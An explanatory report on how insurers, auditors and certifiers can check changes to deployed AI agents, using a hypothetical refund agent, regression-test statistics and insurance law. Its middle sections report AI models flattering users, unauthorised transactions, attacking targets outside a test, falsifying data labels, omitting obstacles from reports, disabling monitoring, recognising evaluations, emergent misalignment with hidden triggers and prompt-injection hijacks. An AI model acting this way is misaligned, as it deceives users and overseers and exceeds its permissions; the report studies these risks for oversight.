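# Third-party checks on modifications to deployed frontier AI systems

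## What changes after release, and who might check it

A frontier AI system is a product or agent that runs on one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. An agent is software that takes actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, as well as producing text. The business that runs the system gives the model written instructions, connects it to data and tools, and limits what the system may do. Businesses continue to change their systems after release, and these changes are called modifications. They include switching to a newer model, rewriting the instructions, adding a tool, loosening a limit or retraining the model on the business's own data.

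Third-party checks on modifications let someone outside the business, such as an insurer, auditor or certifier, examine a change or demand proof that the business examined it. They are needed because a system keeps changing after it is approved. In *Board Oversight of AI*, a July 2026 post on the Oxford law faculty's blog, Erpenbach describes the typical case, in which a supplier's routine update alters how a system behaves, nobody reviews the system again, and the paperwork still refers to the original authorisation. Erpenbach gives no figures for how often this happens.

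### A refund agent and its layers

Suppose a retailer runs an agent that handles refunds. When a customer writes in, the agent looks up the order, compares the complaint with the returns policy, and pays the customer, declines, or passes the case to an employee. It can pay up to $50 without approval. This is an ordinary use of an agent. In its guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the UK's competition regulator, the CMA, lists refunds among the jobs a business might give an agent and warns that the business is responsible if its agent does something illegal.

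The retailer buys access to the model over the internet from the developer, the company that trains it. The retailer is the deployer, meaning it runs a system built on that model for its own business or customers. Between them, the two companies control seven layers.

| Layer | In the refund agent | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A frontier model, called over the internet | The developer trains, updates and retires it; the retailer picks a version from those on offer |
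| Instructions | Text setting out the agent's role, tone and refund rules | The retailer |
| Safeguards | Trained refusals, plus filters for abuse and manipulation | Both: the developer's come with the model, and the retailer adds its own |
| Retrieved data | Order records, the returns policy | The retailer |
| Tools | Order lookup, email, the payment system | The retailer chooses them; outside suppliers may build and update them |
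| Permissions | The $50 limit; the right to read order records but not edit them | The retailer |
| Human approval points | An employee signs off anything over $50 | The retailer |

Published accounts divide responsibility between developer and deployer in much the same way. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) assigns the deployer the choice of models and tools, the policies, the credentials that let the agent into other systems, and operational responsibility. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also holds deploying organisations accountable for what their agents do. Real supply chains are often longer, with platform companies, tool suppliers and app builders between developer and deployer. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for assigning accountability in applications of this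 kind, separates the integrators who build the prompts, tools and interfaces from the deployers who set policy and run the system. The invented retailer does both jobs itself, so the example has only two parties, the developer and the retailer.

If the $50 ceiling appeared only in the model's instructions, a confused or manipulated model might exceed it. IMDA advises businesses to enforce such limits in the surrounding software, especially for higher-risk actions. The retailer's payment system does this by rejecting any refund above $50 that lacks an employee's approval, whatever the model produces.

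Neither company can see the whole system, though. The retailer cannot inspect the inside of the model, and the developer does not know the returns policy or what the payment tool can reach. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information and correspondence with the companies. It describes the agents that businesses build on other companies' platforms as joint products, in which neither the platform nor the business fully controls or sees the other's contribution. Some businesses do not choose the model either. HubSpot's agent builder, one of the case studies, selects it automatically and offers only OpenAI's models.

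At the time of the index, Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three of the 30 agents, and no information on it for 23. Some tests may have been kept private, but a customer or insurer working from public documents would have had little evidence of outside testing. Nearly all of the agents also depended on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so one developer's update can reach many deployers at once.

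### Planned changes and forced ones

The retailer now plans three modifications:

- It wants to move the agent to a newer version of the model.
- It wants to rewrite the instructions, so that conversations are shorter and friendlier.
- It wants to raise the limit on unapproved refunds from $50 to $500.

Only the new model version involves the developer, and the retailer may not have much choice about it. An upstream change is one the developer makes to a model that a deployer's system depends on, and the bluntest kind is retirement. On its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to the model fail after that. Anthropic told customers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did so on 30 November. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised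 variants, while preview versions can be retired with about two weeks' notice. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. On 11 June 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-5 on 11 December. A customer who has retrained a model on its own data gets no extra time, because the retrained version is retired with the base model.

An upstream change can also arrive without such a notice period. Some model names are pointers that the developer can redirect to a different model. On 7 October 2026 OpenAI changed the model behind the name "chat-latest", so software calling that name began to run on a different model without any change by its owner. OpenAI recommends other models for live business use, and a deployer can usually avoid the problem by calling a fixed version. The retailer in the example does this, so it will have weeks or months to test a replacement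 model before the switch. Both developers advise customers to do that testing, but neither makes the switch conditional on it.

The retailer can make the other two changes without the developer or any other outsider knowing. An employee can rewrite the instructions in an afternoon. Raising the refund limit means editing one number in the payment system. The model stays the same, but each mistake can cost more. If the agent wrongly approves 200 claims before anyone notices, the retailer can lose at most $10,000 under the old limit and $100,000 under the new one.

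*Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, defines two terms that help identify which of these changes deserve a new check. It was written by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US firm with its own assurance standard for AI agents, and the Board coordinates financial regulators internationally. An *operating envelope* is the set of tasks, users, tools, permissions and limits within which a business has approved a system to run. A *material change* is a modification that could alter the system's risk, weaken a control or invalidate an earlier assessment.

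The $500 limit takes the agent outside its old envelope. The new model version keeps the same limits, but it may invalidate earlier test results because the retailer ran those tests on a different model. People disagree about changes to instructions. IMDA suggests that minor changes such as prompt refinements can go through a lighter review, and reserves the full governance review for changes like model updates and adjustments to the agent's autonomy. AIUC includes changes to instructions on its proposed list of material changes, alongside changes to the model itself. The refund agent example gives some support to AIUC's stricter reading. A new line asking the agent to "give loyal customers the benefit of the doubt" looks like a change of tone, but it could change the amount refunded by more than the model upgrade does. But a business that edits its instructions every week cannot run a full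 review every week, and a rule requiring one would probably lead to many rushed approvals.

### What the insurer, the auditor and the certifier sell

An *insurer* agrees to cover certain losses in return for a premium from the business. Before selling a policy, it assesses the risk, a process called underwriting, and decides whether to offer cover, at what price, and with what conditions and exclusions. It can later decline to renew the policy or dispute a claim. The insurer is the only one of the three that stands to pay out directly when the agent goes wrong, so it has its own reason to care what the retailer changed.

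An *auditor* sells an examination and a written conclusion. The business under examination usually pays, even where a customer, an investor or a regulator wanted the report. The auditor can withhold a favourable conclusion, qualify it, or resign. The value of the conclusion depends on what the auditor was able to see. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the usual levels of access. A company's own staff have full access to the system's internals. Outside auditors get partial access, typically to documentation and testing procedures, and can do some controlled testing of their own. Independent researchers can only give the system inputs and observe its outputs. The paper also argues that auditing has to continue while a system is in use, because many of the most consequential behaviours appear only after deployment.

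A *certifier* charges an applicant for a certificate, which states that a defined system or organisation met a published standard when assessed. The certifier can refuse, suspend or withdraw the certificate, but this harms the applicant only if someone else, such as a large customer or an insurer, requires one. A certificate may also cover less than its reader assumes. AIUC distinguishes certification, which ordinarily shows conformity with specified criteria, from assurance about a particular deployment, which assesses whether the controls for that use are well designed and work. The retailer's insurer would learn very little about the $500 limit from a certificate covering the developer's management practices.

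These roles can overlap. Under AIUC's scheme, auditors it has accredited assess the controls, while AIUC itself runs recurring technical tests and then issues the certificate. The firm discloses its commercial interest in third-party assurance, but also warns that reliance on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence".

In the refund agent example, the retailer pays all three. It can replace any of them with a competitor, or go without their services unless a law or a contract with someone else requires them. None of them can change the limit in the payment system back to $50. They have influence because they can refuse to sell their services or refuse to pay.

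### Record, notice, consent

Insurers, auditors and certifiers might use that influence to ask for quite different things.

*Documented approval* is a record of who approved a change, on what evidence and when. An outsider who requires it wants the retailer to decide properly and keep proof, but the retailer still makes the decision, and a neat record of a reckless one can satisfy the rule. *Notice* means the retailer must tell an outsider about the change. The retailer still decides, but the outsider can ask questions or, where the contract allows, change its terms. Only *outside consent* gives the outsider a veto, because the change may not go live until a party outside the business agrees.

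Each can bite at different moments. With the refund limit as the example:

| | Before the change | At the next audit or renewal | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented approval | A manager signs a dated record with test results attached; no outsider need see it | The auditor or insurer asks for the record | Claims staff ask for the record, and its absence may start a dispute |
| Notice | The retailer announces the plan, and the outsider can respond | The retailer lists what it changed since last time | The insurer checks whether the retailer told it in time |
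| Outside consent | The limit stays at $50 until the outsider agrees | The outsider looks for changes that went live without its agreement | The insurer may argue that it never accepted a $500 agent |

Documented approval is the easiest of these to overrate. The retailer has to create the record before the change for it to mean anything, but an outsider may not read it until a year later, or until a claim arises. Until then, its only effect is that the manager tests the new limit in case somebody asks. Much published advice recommends nothing beyond this. Erpenbach urges boards to treat material model updates and new integrations as events that may reopen the company's own approval. AIUC gives an example much like the retailer's, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. It would have the business collect configuration records, transaction limits, logs and independent test results,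 but it explicitly leaves the decision on whether the risk is acceptable to the institution that runs the agent, not to the assessor.

A right of consent is harder to use when the developer forces the change. Suppose the retailer's model retires in 60 days, and its insurer, which has a right of consent, takes 70 days to study the replacement. The old agent stops after day 60 even if the insurer refuses or is still deciding, so the retailer must either go live without consent or put employees back on refunds. By contrast, if the insurer vetoes the $500 limit, the retailer loses only the improvement it wanted, because the $50 version keeps working.

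When people say that insurers or certifiers will "require" evidence before a business changes an AI system, it matters which power they mean and when it operates. For the retailer, the questions are whether any of the three can make it produce evidence before the new model, the new instructions or the $500 limit goes live, and what happens to it if it refuses and makes the change anyway.

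## How a change can undo earlier test results, and how much testing reveals it

The retailer presumably tested the refund agent on a few hundred invented complaints before launching it. Those results are for one combination of model, instructions, tools and limits. The best public evidence on whether such results still hold after a change comes from AI companies' published accounts of changes to their own products that unexpectedly caused problems.

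### A model update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through review.

The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI finishes training its models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

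The combined model generally did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, including those on behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, where a small number of people get the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The only warning came from some of the expert testers who chat with each new model before release, who felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the test results and decided to launch.

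The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

If an insurer had required documented approval of this update, the file would have contained good test scores, a favourable user trial and a few uneasy remarks, and many outside readers would probably have approved it too. To do better, they would have had to ask which behaviours nobody had tested. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the numbers look good, and to announce subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this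 one in advance because it expected users to barely notice. The promises improve OpenAI's approval process and give users more notice, but OpenAI still decides whether to launch.

### A few lines of instructions

Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, had two public failures in 2025 that came from its instructions. Early on 14 May it began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports xAI's explanation that somebody had changed the instructions without authorisation to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. Whoever made the change got around xAI's review process for such edits. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had explained a February incident in the same way.

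According to IT-Online, the company announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not edit them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

Less than eight weeks later the instructions changed again. According to the Grok team's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to code elsewhere in the system brought back old instructions that xAI had meant to retire, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. These instructions told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements. The Decoder reports that they also led it to copy the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily switched the chatbot off. xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new instructions.

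The May remedies focused on employees who edit the instructions. In July, an update to other code changed the text reaching the model, so a review that starts when someone edits the prompt may never have started. An insurance policy or certification rule could have the same gap. If the retailer must report "edits to the agent's instructions", it would not have to report a software update that reinstates last year's refund rules. A rule that refers to any change in the text the model receives would cover both direct edits and software updates. It would still work only if nobody could bypass the process that produces the record, as somebody at xAI did in May.

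The retailer's plan to make its agent's conversations shorter and friendlier is more like a change Anthropic made to its coding agent, Claude Code, than like either Grok change, since neither of those was carefully considered. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in March and April 2026 to three changes, one of them an instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the instruction for several weeks, saw no deterioration, and shipped it on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for two Claude models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

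The other two changes were to settings and code. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the agent's default amount of reasoning because the old setting could make it appear to freeze. In Anthropic's tests, the lower setting made the agent slightly less intelligent but much faster. Users disagreed with the tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so the agent kept working without its earlier reasons for what it was doing. The three changes affected different users at different times and looked from outside like a vague general decline. At first neither Anthropic's own use of the product nor its tests reproduced the problem.

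Customers who called the Claude models directly were unaffected, because all three changes were in the product built around the model. An outsider who checked only the model version would have seen no change. Anthropic now runs a broad suite of tests, separately for each model, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and gradually rolls out changes that might make the model less intelligent. This is closer to AIUC's view on whether prompt edits deserve a full review than to IMDA's lighter review for prompt refinements, though Anthropic can automate tests on a scale that a retailer probably can't.

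### The same instruction on a different model

Instructions can also make a system much safer. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces, with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions that made mistakes likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that it published with the model, compares versions with and without a "confirmation policy", a set of instructions telling the agent when to stop and get the user's approval. The policy made a great difference to how often most models carried out unauthorised transactions:

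| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

These rates come from deliberately difficult tests, so they don't predict rates in everyday use. They do show that deleting a passage, as an employee might do to make an agent sound friendlier, can raise the rate substantially. Deleting the policy would multiply the rate by five for GPT-5.6 Sol but by less than two for GPT-6 Astra, so results from testing the instructions on one model are weak evidence about the other.

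The wording of a task can matter as much. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave GPT-6 Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the task description did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the description more explicitly ruled out internet access.

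Developers themselves use instructions to patch a new model's weaknesses. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles from their reports, according to system card passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the company added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. Those instructions apply only in Codex, so the retailer would have to write and test a similar patch. Without one, the refund agent might fail to open an order record and then report on the case as though it had read the record.

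A newer model can also need different instructions to behave as the old one did. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI advises developers who move to that model to revisit lines such as "be concise", because it is already briefer by default. The retailer wants a new model and shorter conversations, and both changes tend to shorten replies. If it makes both at once and customers start complaining that nobody explains refusals, it won't know which to reverse. Testing all four combinations of old and new model with old and new instructions would show which change was responsible, but would take twice as much testing as comparing only the old model and instructions with the new ones.

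A newer version can also be less safe in some respects. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user wanted in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, although the rates were low. It found that the GPT-6.2 models were less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In response, it adjusted the models' refusals.

### Retraining on the business's own data

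Businesses also fine-tune models, which means training them further on chosen examples. The retailer might use several thousand past refund conversations. One would expect the model to get better at refunds and otherwise stay the same.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) showed in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that models fine-tuned only to write insecure code gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some suggested violence as a way to make quick cash. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. They usually measure it by asking the retrained model a handful of open-ended questions and having a second model score each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, which is roughly how well the answer respects human interests. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below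 30 for alignment.

Fine-tuning can make a model give misaligned answers even when an auditor reading the training data would find nothing harmful in it. *Position* (2026), a paper that asks misalignment researchers for stronger evidence, reports fine-tuning a model on examples of aesthetic preferences and collecting 150 answers to each of eight questions. Of these 1,200 answers, 918 were coherent, and 54 of the 918 (5.88%) were misaligned. After fine-tuning on scatological preferences, 47 of 1,039 coherent answers (4.52%) were misaligned. For comparison, the paper cites a rate of 4.01% from another team that used deliberately misaligned code.

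How often this happens is disputed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Most models learned their task before they became misaligned, so stopping the training early usually avoided the problem while keeping over 90% of the improvement on the task. Where a developer does not let customers stop early, they can lower the learning rate, which makes each training step smaller. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment. But misalignment was concentrated in models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and grew with size, so a business that fine-tunes a frontier model is probably at higher risk.

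A repaired model may still be misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common fixes: diluting the bad data with good data, retraining afterwards on examples of good behaviour, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model associates it with that instruction. All three could appear to work on standard tests, but the misalignment came back when a prompt contained certain contextual triggers, which the researchers found hard to predict. If the retailer applied one of these fixes and its model then passed the standard test, its certifier would have only weak grounds for confidence.

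The standard test is also crude. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues built a broader one in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause broad misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. They excluded test items from the same subject area as the training data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice would not count as broadly misaligned for giving more of it.

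Models with almost the same overall score misbehaved in quite different ways. An insurer who sees only the overall score cannot tell whether a retrained agent has become more likely to lie to customers or to give them dangerous advice, and these lead to different claims. The control models showed almost no effect, which should reassure a retailer whose refund conversations are decent. But Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so their results don't show how much the outcome would vary between repeats of the same training.

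### How many runs a regression test needs

Testers usually look for damage after a change with a regression test, which runs the same tests on the old and new versions to see what got worse. OpenAI, for instance, tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so one run of each case proves little. Testers have to compare failure rates, and measured rates vary by chance.

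Suppose the old refund agent mishandles 2% of cases and the new one 4%. In 200 runs of each version, the retailer would expect about four failures from the old and eight from the new. A gap that small often appears by luck between two identical systems. Statisticians deal with this by fixing two numbers in advance. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a change that is real. For an old failure rate p₁ and a new one p₂, the number of runs needed for each version is approximately:

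n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.04, this is 7.84 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 runs per version and 2,280 in all. With only 200 runs of each, the retailer would detect the doubling about one time in five. The required number depends heavily on how common the failure is and how much it changes:

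| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | about 140 |
| 2% | 4% | about 1,140 |
| 2% | 3% | about 3,800 |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | about 11,700 |

A modest test therefore catches a disastrous rise in the failure rate but misses a doubling. If an insurer asks the retailer to show "no statistically significant deterioration", the retailer has an incentive to run a small test, because that is the easiest way to comply. With four failures in 200 runs before the change and eight in 200 after it, the retailer could truthfully report that the difference was not significant. The insurer would learn more by asking how high the new failure rate could plausibly be, given the results. The retailer would then have a reason to run a larger test, since more runs narrow the range of plausible rates.

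Suppose the new version never fails in testing. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent runs would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. So 3,000 clean runs rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate much above 0.1%, but they don't rule out 0.1% itself. For a retailer that handles 100,000 refunds a year, that rate would mean 100 bad ones. They could cost up to $5,000 at the old $50 limit and up to $50,000 at the new $500 limit, so the same test result can be strong enough to justify the old limit but too weak to justify the new one.

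A standard that uses a percentage threshold, as AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, does with its 10% threshold, also needs to define what it is a percentage of. If the pass rate falls from 99% to 98%, it has dropped by about 1%, but the failure rate has doubled. Anthropic's "3% drop" in the Claude Code tests is also ambiguous, because the company does not say whether it means three percentage points or 3% of the earlier score. For a system that passes 99% of its tests, if a review is required when the pass rate falls by a tenth, failures could rise from 1% to almost 11% without triggering one. If a review is required when the failure rate rises by a tenth, the trigger is a failure rate of 1.1%, and reliably detecting that change would take about 163,000 runs of each version.

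All these figures assume that the runs are independent and resemble the real work, but often they aren't independent. If the retailer writes 60 complaints and runs each one 20 times, it has 1,200 runs but only 60 situations. Statisticians adjust by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats and ρ measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.3, the 1,200 runs are equivalent to about 180 independent ones. The experiments with 150 answers to each of eight questions have the same weakness. Domingues and colleagues note that reported misalignment rates are sensitive to the choice of questions, grading model and thresholds. A business that wants a favourable result has some room to choose all three unless the outsider fixes them beforehand.

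Testing more behaviours makes false alarms more likely. If the retailer checks eight behaviours, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in three if the checks are independent. An insurer with a right of consent might then block a harmless update. A sensible procedure would re-test any flagged behaviour on fresh cases before anyone refuses the update.

### What a passed test can still miss

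The failures that matter most to an insurer may be too rare to measure with any test the retailer could afford. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past internal coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. For each task it kept the earlier conversation fixed, had each model produce the next turn, and used a monitoring model to flag misbehaviour. Serious misbehaviour includes deleting stored data without asking and disabling monitoring. OpenAI counted 73 serious flags for Sol (0.135%) and 34 for Astra (0.063%). By the formula above, detecting a gap of that size reliably takes about 30,000 runs per model. In a test of 3,000 runs per model, the retailer would expect about four serious events from Sol and two from Astra, too few to tell whether the rates differ. Although Astra's total was lower, it received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

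In another test in the same system card, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task and found that the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, an evaluator who ran the task 100 times would have about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

Short tests can also miss problems that arise in long tasks. An agent that makes an error on 0.1% of its steps looks excellent when tested one step at a time, but over a 100-step task it has nearly a 10% chance of making at least one error, if errors are independent. Some faults don't appear in short tests at all. Claude Code's forgetting bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and it got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and staff use. OpenAI's simulation was large, but it replayed only the last turn of each task, so it could not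 show how errors accumulate over a whole run.

Attackers can also try more than once. Gray Swan, a security testing company, measured how often hidden instructions in web pages, files and similar material could hijack GPT-6 Astra. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refund agent that pays up to $500 gives attackers a reason to keep trying, so a test that sends each fraudulent complaint once will underestimate the risk.

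Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples at its higher reasoning settings, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence either way.

More runs cannot fix every one of these problems. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits with different amounts of access to a model's internals, numbers of queries and computing power. Extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper access in estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people, but access to the internals was decisive in detecting whether a developer had swapped in the model's answer to a different question. The first two simulations used small models that the researchers had trained themselves, so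 the exact trade-offs may not carry over to frontier systems. The distinction is still useful to an insurer, because a large sample is a good way to estimate how often the agent fails but a poor way to detect that the business has tampered with the evidence or tested a version other than the one in use.

Because tests before release give only a partial view, Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating an audit as continuous statistical monitoring. The auditor sets a limit on some kind of failure and keeps estimating, with stated uncertainty, whether the live system is within it. The retailer could begin this during the release. If it handles 1,000 refund requests a day and sends a tenth of them to the new version, it collects 1,140 real cases in under 12 days, well within the 60 days' notice of a forced model change. To test the new $500 refund limit, it could have an employee approve every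 refund between $50 and $500 during the trial and record how often the agent would have paid wrongly. The sample would come from real customers, including dishonest ones, before the agent could pay out $500 on its own.

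## The contract terms through which an insurer can demand evidence

Good tests cost money, and the retailer can skip them unless someone makes missing results expensive. An insurer can do that through the terms of a policy, but only at certain moments, and its remedies differ by country. Suppose the retailer buys a one-year policy on 1 January that covers losses from its refund agent's mistakes.

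### The proposal form

A proposal form is the questionnaire a business fills in when it applies for insurance. The insurer can ask for almost anything on it, including test results, the refund limit and the name of whoever approves changes, and can refuse to quote without this information. The law determines the consequences for the business if an answer is wrong or missing.

British businesses have the widest duty. The UK's *Insurance Act 2015* requires a business to make a "fair presentation of the risk", which means disclosing every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to show a prudent insurer that it should ask more. A circumstance is material if it would influence whether a prudent insurer takes the risk, or on what terms. A company is treated as knowing what its senior managers and the people arranging its insurance know, and it ought to know what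 a reasonable search would reveal. The retailer's finance director could not claim ignorance of a limit in the payment system that one question to the software team would have uncovered.

In Germany and France, the applicant's duty to disclose depends more on what the insurer asks. Germany's Insurance Contract Act (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2007) requires applicants to disclose any relevant facts they know that the insurer has asked about in writing. According to *La fausse déclaration intentionnelle du risque* (Mespoulet-Beauves, Gamet and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French insurance ombudsman, French insurers cannot complain of an imprecise answer to a vague question. "Do you test your AI systems?" is vague in this way. An insurer that wants to know how many test runs the retailer made, and on which version, has to ask for those details.

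If a British business deliberately or recklessly breaks its duty, the insurer can cancel the contract from the start, refuse every claim and keep the premium. After an honest mistake, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done had it known the truth. If it would have refused to insure the business, it can still cancel from the start but must return the premium. If it would only have charged more, it can reduce its payments in proportion. Suppose the retailer paid $10,000 and the correct premium was $16,000. The insurer then pays 10,000 ÷ 16,000, or 62.5%, of each claim, which is $62,500 on a $100,000 loss. *Article L113-9 of the French Insurance Code* applies the same calculation to honest errors discovered after a loss.

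In the United States, state law governs most of these contract terms. In Illinois, an insurer can rescind a policy, meaning cancel it as though it had never existed, if the application contained a misrepresentation that was material or intended to deceive.

In a 2022 Illinois dispute, the insurer Travelers sought to void a cyber policy about three months after issuing it. The policyholder, the electronics manufacturer International Control Services (ICS), had suffered a ransomware attack in December 2020. When it applied for the policy, it stated that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Travelers issued the policy in April 2022, and attackers struck again in May. According to Insurance Journal (2022), Travelers' investigation found that ICS used the control only for its firewall, and not for its server or any other digital asset.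 Travelers refused the claim and on 6 July asked a federal court to void the policy, whose limit the law firm Reed Smith (2022) puts at $1 million. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports Travelers' argument that it would never have issued the policy had it known. On 26 August the two companies jointly asked the court to rescind the policy from its inception, leaving ICS without cover for past, present or future claims. Because they settled, no judge ruled on whether ICS's answer was false or how much it mattered.

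Travelers had accepted the answer in April and checked it only after the attack. Its case also depended on the answer being wrong when ICS gave it. If the retailer truthfully writes "$50" on its form in January and raises the limit in June, it has not misrepresented anything.

### Conditions before cover starts

An insurer can close part of that gap with a policy term that delays the start of cover until it receives evidence, such as an independent test report on the refund agent. Lawyers call this a condition precedent. Without the report there is no cover, so the insurer need not prove that anyone lied or was careless.

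The same kind of term can apply to a single change. The policy could cover refunds up to $50 from 1 January and refunds up to $500 only from the day the insurer accepts test results for the higher limit. This would give the retailer a reason to produce the evidence before making the change, which few of the other terms do.

Pinsent Masons' *Insurance Act 2015 changes to conditions precedent* explains that, under English law, an insurer can decline a claim if the policyholder breaches a condition precedent to liability, but is only entitled to damages for breach of a "mere" condition. Those damages are usually small for a late document, because the insurer rarely suffers much measurable loss. Calling every term a condition precedent does not solve this problem, because a court may find that the label does not suit the term.

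### Safeguards and inspections during the policy

A policy can also require the retailer to keep certain safeguards in place, such as an employee's approval for every refund over $50. In English law, such a strict promise is a warranty. Breaking one used to end the insurer's liability permanently, even if the business remedied the breach the next day. Section 10 of the *Insurance Act 2015* abolished that rule, so cover now stops during the breach and resumes once the business has remedied it.

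If the retailer removes the approval step on 1 March and restores it on 1 May, the insurer does not have to pay for a wrong refund made on 10 April. It must pay for one made on 10 May, unless the loss stems from something that happened while the step was missing, such as the agent marking a fraudster's account as trusted in April.

Section 11 also protects the business when a term tends to reduce the risk of a particular kind of loss, or of loss at a particular time or place. The insurer cannot rely on a breach of such a term if the retailer shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that actually happened, in the circumstances in which it happened. For example, if a thief steals customer records through the agent's email tool in April, the insurer cannot rely on the missing approval step for refunds.

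Section 11 does not apply to a term that defines the risk as a whole. An insurer might therefore try to write the operating envelope into the cover by describing the insured activity as "an agent paying refunds of up to $50 without approval". Larger refunds would then fall outside the policy. Insurers can also contract out of sections 10 and 11 with business customers, provided that the harsher term is clear and they draw attention to it beforehand. German law is broadly similar. If a policyholder breaks a safeguard clause, the outcome depends on how badly it was at fault and, unless it acted fraudulently, on whether the breach contributed to the loss.

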